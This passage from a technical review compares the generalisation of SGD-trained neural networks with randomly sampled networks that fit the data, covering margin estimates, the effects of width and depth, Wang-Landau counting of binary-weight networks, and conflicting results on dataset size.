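| Most accurate third | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

As networks widen, accuracy rises from 83% to 90% among those with a Frobenius-normalised margin of 0.2, but falls from 83% to 75% among those with a gradient-normalised margin of 1.2. Neither trend shows whether a typical sampled network improves with width.

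The gradient-based estimate is the better guide to the distance from the boundary, but its bins still don't allow a fair comparison between widths. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the networks that fit the data, which needs no normaliser. For most of their tasks, this measure doesn't support the claim that random sampling improves with width.

### What widening did

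The average test accuracy of SGD-trained networks rose clearly with width for all three architectures on both datasets. In the LeNet plots for widths from the narrowest to 4/6, their Lipschitz-normalised loss also fell strongly, which indicates a larger geometric margin. For sampled networks, the loss fell only slightly and the average accuracy stayed about the same, except for LeNet on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose up to a width of 2/6 and then levelled off.

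The chance that a random draw fits the training data also stayed about constant as the networks widened. The Gaussian-process limit predicts this for wide networks, and it held approximately even for small ones. SGD still reached better networks as the width grew, so the improvement can't come from good networks becoming more common among those that fit.

Peleg and Hein also took 500 LeNets that Guess and Check had accepted, each of which labelled all 16 training images of 0 and 7 correctly, and trained them further with SGD. Their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and nearly every network improved. The results looked no different from those of SGD started at ordinary random weights, so starting from a perfect fit gave no apparent advantage. This is the experiment's most direct evidence for SGD's bias, because it compares each network with itself. The architecture and training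 images stay the same, and the network makes no training errors before or after.

The experiment also separates two meanings of volume. If good networks filled most of the space of fitting weights, random draws from that space should have had about 95% accuracy. They did not on this task, which counts against the volume hypothesis in the form that Guess and Check tests. But gradient descent reached good networks from almost every starting point, which is what Wu and colleagues meant in 2017 by large basins of attraction. Because basins are defined in terms of gradient descent, that version of the hypothesis can't show that the choice of training procedure is unimportant.

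The architecture still contributes a lot. With 16 training images and two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, a typical sampled LeNet about 83%, and a well-trained one about 96%. Most of the gain over guessing on this task therefore comes without gradient descent. Only the additional gain from SGD grows with width.

### A narrow network can do better than SGD makes it

Narrow networks might have scored worse because they can't represent an accurate boundary. To check, Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images. It fitted all of them and was considerably more accurate on the test set than the same network trained on a few images. For LeNet on MNIST, this network has 269 weights, fewer than the number of training images. So good weight settings exist even at the smallest width, but SGD doesn't find them with 32 or fewer training images.

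Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find the good weights, in which case the trend towards larger networks would partly reflect a weakness of SGD. The 400-image result doesn't settle this, because the extra images carry information about the classes that is missing from the small training set, and perhaps no procedure could choose those weights without it. The result does rule out the simplest account, that wide networks do better because only they can represent the right boundary.

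### Depth had the opposite effect

To compare depths, Peleg and Hein started from the LeNet of width 2/6 and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer, which reduced the MNIST version from 4,753 weights to 198. They did the same with the fully connected network and also compared residual networks of different depths.

| Change | Procedure | Estimated geometric margin in LeNet | Average test accuracy | Chance that a draw fits |
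|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | SGD | Much larger | Higher | Not applicable |
| Wider | Random sampling | Slightly larger | About the same, with some gain for LeNet on CIFAR-10 | About the same |
| Deeper | SGD | Smaller | The same or lower, depending on the task | Not applicable |
| Deeper | Random sampling | Smaller | Lower | Lower |

Extra layers hurt both procedures, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. Deeper random networks produce more complex functions, so fewer of them fit a small training set, and those that do are less accurate. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and much evidence from larger training sets shows that it can help. In the matrix-recovery task of Alexander and colleagues, extra layers even helped random sampling, so the effect of depth seems to depend on whether the functions that deep random networks tend to produce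 resemble the target.

The depth results also include a case where margin changed but accuracy did not. As SGD-trained LeNets on 0 and 7 got deeper, their estimated margin shrank, but test accuracy stayed about the same. On harder pairs, such as 3 and 5, both fell. A smaller margin apparently doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the classes are easy to tell apart.

### How much of the improvement the margin explains

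The width results agree with all three links of the margin account. SGD found larger margins than random sampling, its margins grew with width, and accuracy grew with them. But Peleg and Hein varied the width and measured margin and accuracy, rather than varying the margin with everything else fixed, so their experiment can't show that the larger margins caused the higher accuracy. Farhang and colleagues matched the normalised margins of sampled and trained networks and still found a difference in accuracy. That result and the SGD networks that Peleg and Hein stopped after one pass suggest that SGD's advantage includes something besides the normalised margin, though errors in measuring the margin could explain part of the remainder.

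That measurement is indirect. It divides by the largest gradient over the training and test images together, so a single test image with a large gradient can make every training margin of that network look smaller. Test images near the boundary may both have large gradients and be hard to classify, so including them in the divisor might also create some of the correlation with test accuracy. This alone is unlikely to explain a strong trend across four widths, but an adversarial search on the training images would take little compute for such small networks and would give upper bounds on the actual distances to compare with the estimates.

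Width may also have changed how far training got. Under Kaiming initialisation the neurons' outputs are about the same size at every width, so one gradient step on the last layer changes the scores roughly in proportion to the number of neurons feeding it. The narrowest LeNet has 3 such neurons and the one at width 4/6 has 56. If both used the same learning rate, a step on that layer had about 19 times as much effect in the wide network, which may therefore have made more of the slow progress towards a large margin by step 480. The narrow networks might catch up with more steps or a higher learning rate. That would weaken the claim that width strengthens SGD's bias towards large margins, but not the claim that the bias exists.

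Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to a bias of SGD, not of the architecture. Their random sampling results do rule out that widening makes good networks more common among those that fit the training data. But the architecture and SGD could still produce the benefit together. A wider network gives SGD more randomly initialised neurons to strengthen, and some of them already point in useful directions, as in the examples of Telgarsky and of Vardi and colleagues. Random sampling can't use these neurons in the same way because it never strengthens one neuron over another. The benefit would then depend on both the extra neurons and a procedure that selects among them.

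The tasks are also tiny, with at most 32 training images in the main experiments and 128 in one check on the digits 0 and 7. The plots of margin against accuracy use a single set of training images for each task and size, and the accuracy curves average over only four sets, so an unusual choice of images could affect the size of the trends. Their direction is unlikely to be due to chance, because they also appeared with other class pairs and architectures. Small networks and training sets do have an advantage here, because the experiment needs width to make a difference, and Dziugaite and colleagues found that it rarely did in their much larger networks. Peleg and Hein explain why widening layers from a few neurons to several dozen helps on these tasks, but widening a network that trains on 50,000 images may help for other reasons.

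## Whether the difference persists with more training data

Peleg and Hein's comparison used small training sets because every extra image makes a random fit rarer. The chance of a fit falls faster with more classes. With ten, a classifier that guessed at random would fit 600 images once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Two groups have used a method from statistical physics to study such rare networks, and their results conflict. One found that typical networks with a low training loss predict at least as well as those trained by SGD. The other found that networks trained by gradient descent predict better at every training set size, though their lead mostly shrinks as the data grow.

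### Counting networks with a random walk

In *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, Wang and Landau (2000) showed how to count the arrangements of a physical system, such as a magnet, at each possible energy. Pakman and colleagues applied the method to neural networks, counting weight settings by training and test accuracy. Each weight in their networks is +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that label A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q.

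The method estimates g with a random walk through the weight settings. It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q) and a factor f = e, about 2.718, and repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few random weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
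4. Once every pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, set the visit counts to zero and replace f by √f.

Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, so the walk becomes less likely to return to common pairs and moves towards rare ones. The visits even out when g is proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues stopped after f had shrunk to about 1.000008. Wang and Landau checked the method on a 32 × 32 model of a magnet whose exact counts are known, and the average error in the logarithm of the count was 0.035%.

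An idealised example shows why the walk can fit training sets that are too large for guessing. Suppose networks become ten times rarer with each additional training image they classify correctly, and a random change to a few weights gains a correct image 5% of the time and loses one 50% of the time. With correct estimates of g, the walk accepts every gain but only one loss in ten, so gains and losses become equally frequent. Starting from no correct images, it fits 10 images after about 1,100 steps on average and 600 images after about 3.6 million. Guessing would take 10¹⁰ and 10⁶⁰⁰ draws, respectively. The walk also has to estimate g as it goes, but at f = e about 1,400 visits are enough to raise an estimate by a factor of 10⁶⁰⁰.

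Real networks are harder to explore, so Pakman and colleagues limited the walks to networks with at most five training errors and a 10-point range of test accuracy around the most common value. They ran four or six walks in parallel on overlapping ranges, and the walks occasionally swapped networks. The longest run took 969 million steps per walk. The method gives the relative number of interpolating networks at each test accuracy, but not the share of all networks that interpolate. A walk could also miss networks reachable only through settings with more than five errors. The researchers illustrated the variation between runs with four runs on 30 MNIST images, which is little evidence of how much runs on 600 images vary.

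Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, had already used the method on networks with two-valued weights. They counted weight settings by training loss alone, so their results don't show how well the networks generalise.

### Sampled networks that match or beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, adapted the method to ordinary continuous weights. Their variant uses forces to move the weights, as chemistry simulations do with molecules. It estimates the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings, at each combination of training loss and test performance.

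Yang and colleagues used two classification tasks, with 40 training points on a spiral and 250 MNIST training images, and two regression tasks, with training on half of a set of 1,460 houses and 80% of a set of 561 polymers. They also ran an experiment with 2,500 CIFAR images. At low training loss, the most common networks usually performed as well as or better than those that SGD reached at the same loss. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage.

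The advantage was larger in narrow networks and disappeared at a width of 1,000 neurons. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD far more than it helps random sampling. It also fits the Gaussian-process limit, in which the accuracy of sampled networks stops changing as they widen. So the two groups disagree about which procedure does better in narrow networks, but agree that SGD gains on random sampling as networks widen.

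An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found an even clearer advantage for sampling. Networks trained by gradient descent were much less accurate than typical sampled ones under every condition tested. But the researchers trained on all the examples at once, without the noise of small batches, which may have been a weak form of training.

### What equal training loss compares

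Rescaling can confound a comparison at equal training loss, because a network with a small margin can match the loss of one with a wide margin if its weights are large enough.

Yang and colleagues limited this for the sampled networks by keeping every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width. Without a limit, the volume of weights that fit the data would be infinite. SGD has no such limit unless the researchers impose one. For example, a sampled three-layer network might have an output margin of 4.6 on every example of a two-class task, which gives a loss of 0.01. If a network trained with SGD has weights 1.5 times as large, its scores are 3.4 times as large for the same boundary. It then reaches a loss of 0.01 with margins that would be only 1.4 at the sampled network's scale, where the loss would be 0.23. Matching the networks by loss would therefore pair a wide-margin sampled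 network with a narrow-margin trained one. If SGD's weights were smaller, the bias would go the other way.

Limiting the weights also changes which networks random sampling selects. Guess and Check accepts any network whose outputs have the right signs. When the weights can't grow, requiring a low loss means requiring output margins that are large for the size of the weights.

In the earlier example of 16 perpendicular training inputs of length R, random flat boundaries that fit the inputs are about 3% of R away from them on average, while the widest-margin boundary is 25% of R away. If the length of w is limited to 20/R, the largest possible output margin on all 16 inputs is 5. If we also accept only classifiers with an average loss of at most 0.1, their average output margin is at least 2.25, so the average distance to the boundary is at least 11% of R. The rule for accepting a sample therefore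 provides some of the margin that gradient descent has to reach without it.

Rescaling can't explain the results on houses and polymers. Enlarging a regression network's predictions moves them away from their targets, so it can't lower the loss at will. The high-entropy advantage in regression is therefore better evidence that typical fits can be good. But a regression network has no decision boundary, so these tasks can't test the role of the geometric margin.

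### Networks with weights of +1 and −1

Pakman and colleagues did not use the loss. They counted only networks with no training errors, as Guess and Check does, and took the most common test accuracy among them as the result of random sampling. Each weight can take only two values, so the weights can't be rescaled. The base network has one convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and an output for each of ten classes, for a total of 75,958 weights. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 hidden neurons.

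For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which updates ordinary decimal weights but uses only their signs to compute the scores. They trained one version on all the examples at once (full batch) and another in small batches (SGD). Both versions used Adam, so the margin theorems for plain gradient descent don't carry over directly. The table shows test accuracy for the base network. The last column is the test error of the sampled networks divided by that of the full-batch networks.

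| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full batch | SGD | Full-batch lead, points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

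Gradient-based training did better in all 36 comparisons, which covered three networks, two datasets, three training-set sizes and two ways of training (SGD and full-batch). Its lead shrank in every case as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, the lead grew slightly in three of the six cases for SGD and in one of the six for full-batch training.

Part of the shrinkage occurs because both procedures improve with more data, which leaves less room for a difference in percentage points as they approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the sampled base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrank by either measure. If the MNIST lead in percentage points kept shrinking at each doubling by the same factor as from 300 to 600 images,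 it would still be about 3.4 points at the full 60,000. Two training set sizes are a poor basis for such a forecast, but they give no reason to expect the lead to disappear soon.

The noise of small batches doesn't explain the lead, since full-batch training beat SGD in 16 of 18 cases.

### Why typical fits improve with data

The sampled networks' accuracy on MNIST rose from 28.5% to 75.0%, and their accuracies clustered more tightly around the most common value. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) offer an explanation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the basin of low loss around each solution using Huang and colleagues' method. They then repeated the measurement on the same solutions, using the loss on a smaller dataset.

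A fully connected network trained on only 60 MNIST images had the largest basin and about 67.5% test accuracy. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fitted those 60 and had 97.7% test accuracy, but its basin was far smaller. Accurate solutions therefore exist when data are scarce, but training hardly ever finds them. Adding images shrinks almost every basin, and the basins of inaccurate networks soon disappear because those networks get the new images wrong. The accurate solutions then have the largest remaining basins.

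The largest distance the weights could move before leaving the basin fell as a power of the number of training images. The exponent was −0.18 for the fully connected MNIST network, so ten times as much data reduced the distance by about a third, and −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST. Architectures and training methods that did well with little data tended to have basins that shrank less as data was added.

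These are volumes of single basins, but random sampling depends on the total volumes of the good and bad basins. Many small basins can have more total volume than a few large ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this is why, on a spiral-shaped dataset and on modular arithmetic, training with more data sometimes reached basins that weren't the largest.

Their result also limits how margins can be compared. If a wide basin goes with a boundary far from the training data, as Huang and colleagues argued, then the networks trained on 60 images would have wide margins on those images and still generalise badly. A boundary that stays a given distance from 60,000 images stays at least that far from any 60 of them, so adding images can reduce the widest possible margin but never increase it. A larger margin can therefore be a sign of a better network only when both networks have the same training set.

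### What doubling the hidden layer did

Peleg and Hein found that, with 32 or fewer training images, the test accuracy of random sampling stayed about the same as networks got wider. Pakman and colleagues found a small gain. This table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the hidden layer grows from 64 to 128 neurons.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full batch | SGD |
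|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| | 300 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +5.3 |
| | 600 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| | 300 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +7.5 |
| | 600 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +4.1 |

Averaged over the six rows, the gain from width is 1.5 points for random sampling, 1.5 for full-batch training and 4.6 for SGD. Only SGD gained clearly more than random sampling, so the benefit of width that Peleg and Hein attribute to training appears here for only one of the two training methods. Even that gain may reflect unstable training as much as a preference for better boundaries. With 300 MNIST images, accuracy varied by about 8 points for the SGD-trained base networks and about 3 for the wider ones, so the wide networks probably had fewer bad runs.

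The gains for random sampling are small, and Pakman and colleagues don't report their spread. Still, five of the six are positive, and the largest is at 30 images, within the range that Peleg and Hein studied, so more data can't be the reason for the disagreement over width. Pakman and colleagues used ten classes instead of two, and weights with two possible values instead of a continuous range. They also widened only one layer, and only once. The gain from 64 to 128 neurons could mean that networks of this size haven't yet reached the wide limit, where further widening would bring no gain.

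Adding a layer narrowed the full-batch lead in all six cases, mostly because full-batch training got worse each time. This looks like the trend in matrix recovery, where Alexander and colleagues proved that random sampling generalises when the depth is large enough relative to the width, but here random sampling improved in only three cases and got worse in the other three.

### Whether dataset size explains the conflict

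Pakman and colleagues argue that training set size explains why the earlier results disagree. In their view, gradient descent did better in Peleg and Hein's experiments because the training sets were small, and sampling did as well or better in Yang and colleagues' experiments because the training sets were large.

The training set sizes don't fit this well. Yang and colleagues found their advantage with 40 spiral points and 250 MNIST images. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues found random sampling 8 to 17 percentage points behind full-batch training and 6 to 15 behind SGD. Forty points may be plenty for a spiral in a plane, but the two MNIST experiments used nearly the same number of images.

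The rule for accepting a sampled network separates the studies better. Peleg and Hein accepted any network without training errors, as did Pakman and colleagues, and both studies found gradient descent ahead. Yang and colleagues and the 2022 study compared networks at a low training loss, and found that typical sampled networks did as well as gradient descent or better. Chiang et al. also found a tie when they compared networks with similar normalised losses. If requiring a low loss under bounded weights in effect requires a large margin, the margin account would predict that sampling does as well as gradient descent in these comparisons. The type of weight could also matter, because two-valued weights may suit random sampling or BinaryConnect differently from ordinary ones.

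One could separate these explanations by repeating the random walk on the same two-valued networks, using training loss instead of training accuracy in the acceptance rule. If the typical low-loss network then matched gradient descent at 300 images, the acceptance rule would be the likely cause. If it still trailed by 10 points or more, the likely cause would be the weights or the training method.

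Neither study measured margins, so nobody has checked whether the networks that beat random sampling at 600 images also have decision boundaries farther from the training images. Yang and colleagues used the gap between class scores only to make test accuracy a smooth quantity, and Pakman and colleagues mention margins only when citing the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. The two-valued networks would be convenient for this check because every weight matrix of a given shape has the same Frobenius norm, the square root of its number of entries. Output margins within one architecture therefore need no correction for scale. An adversarial search on the 600 training images could then estimate the geometric margins.
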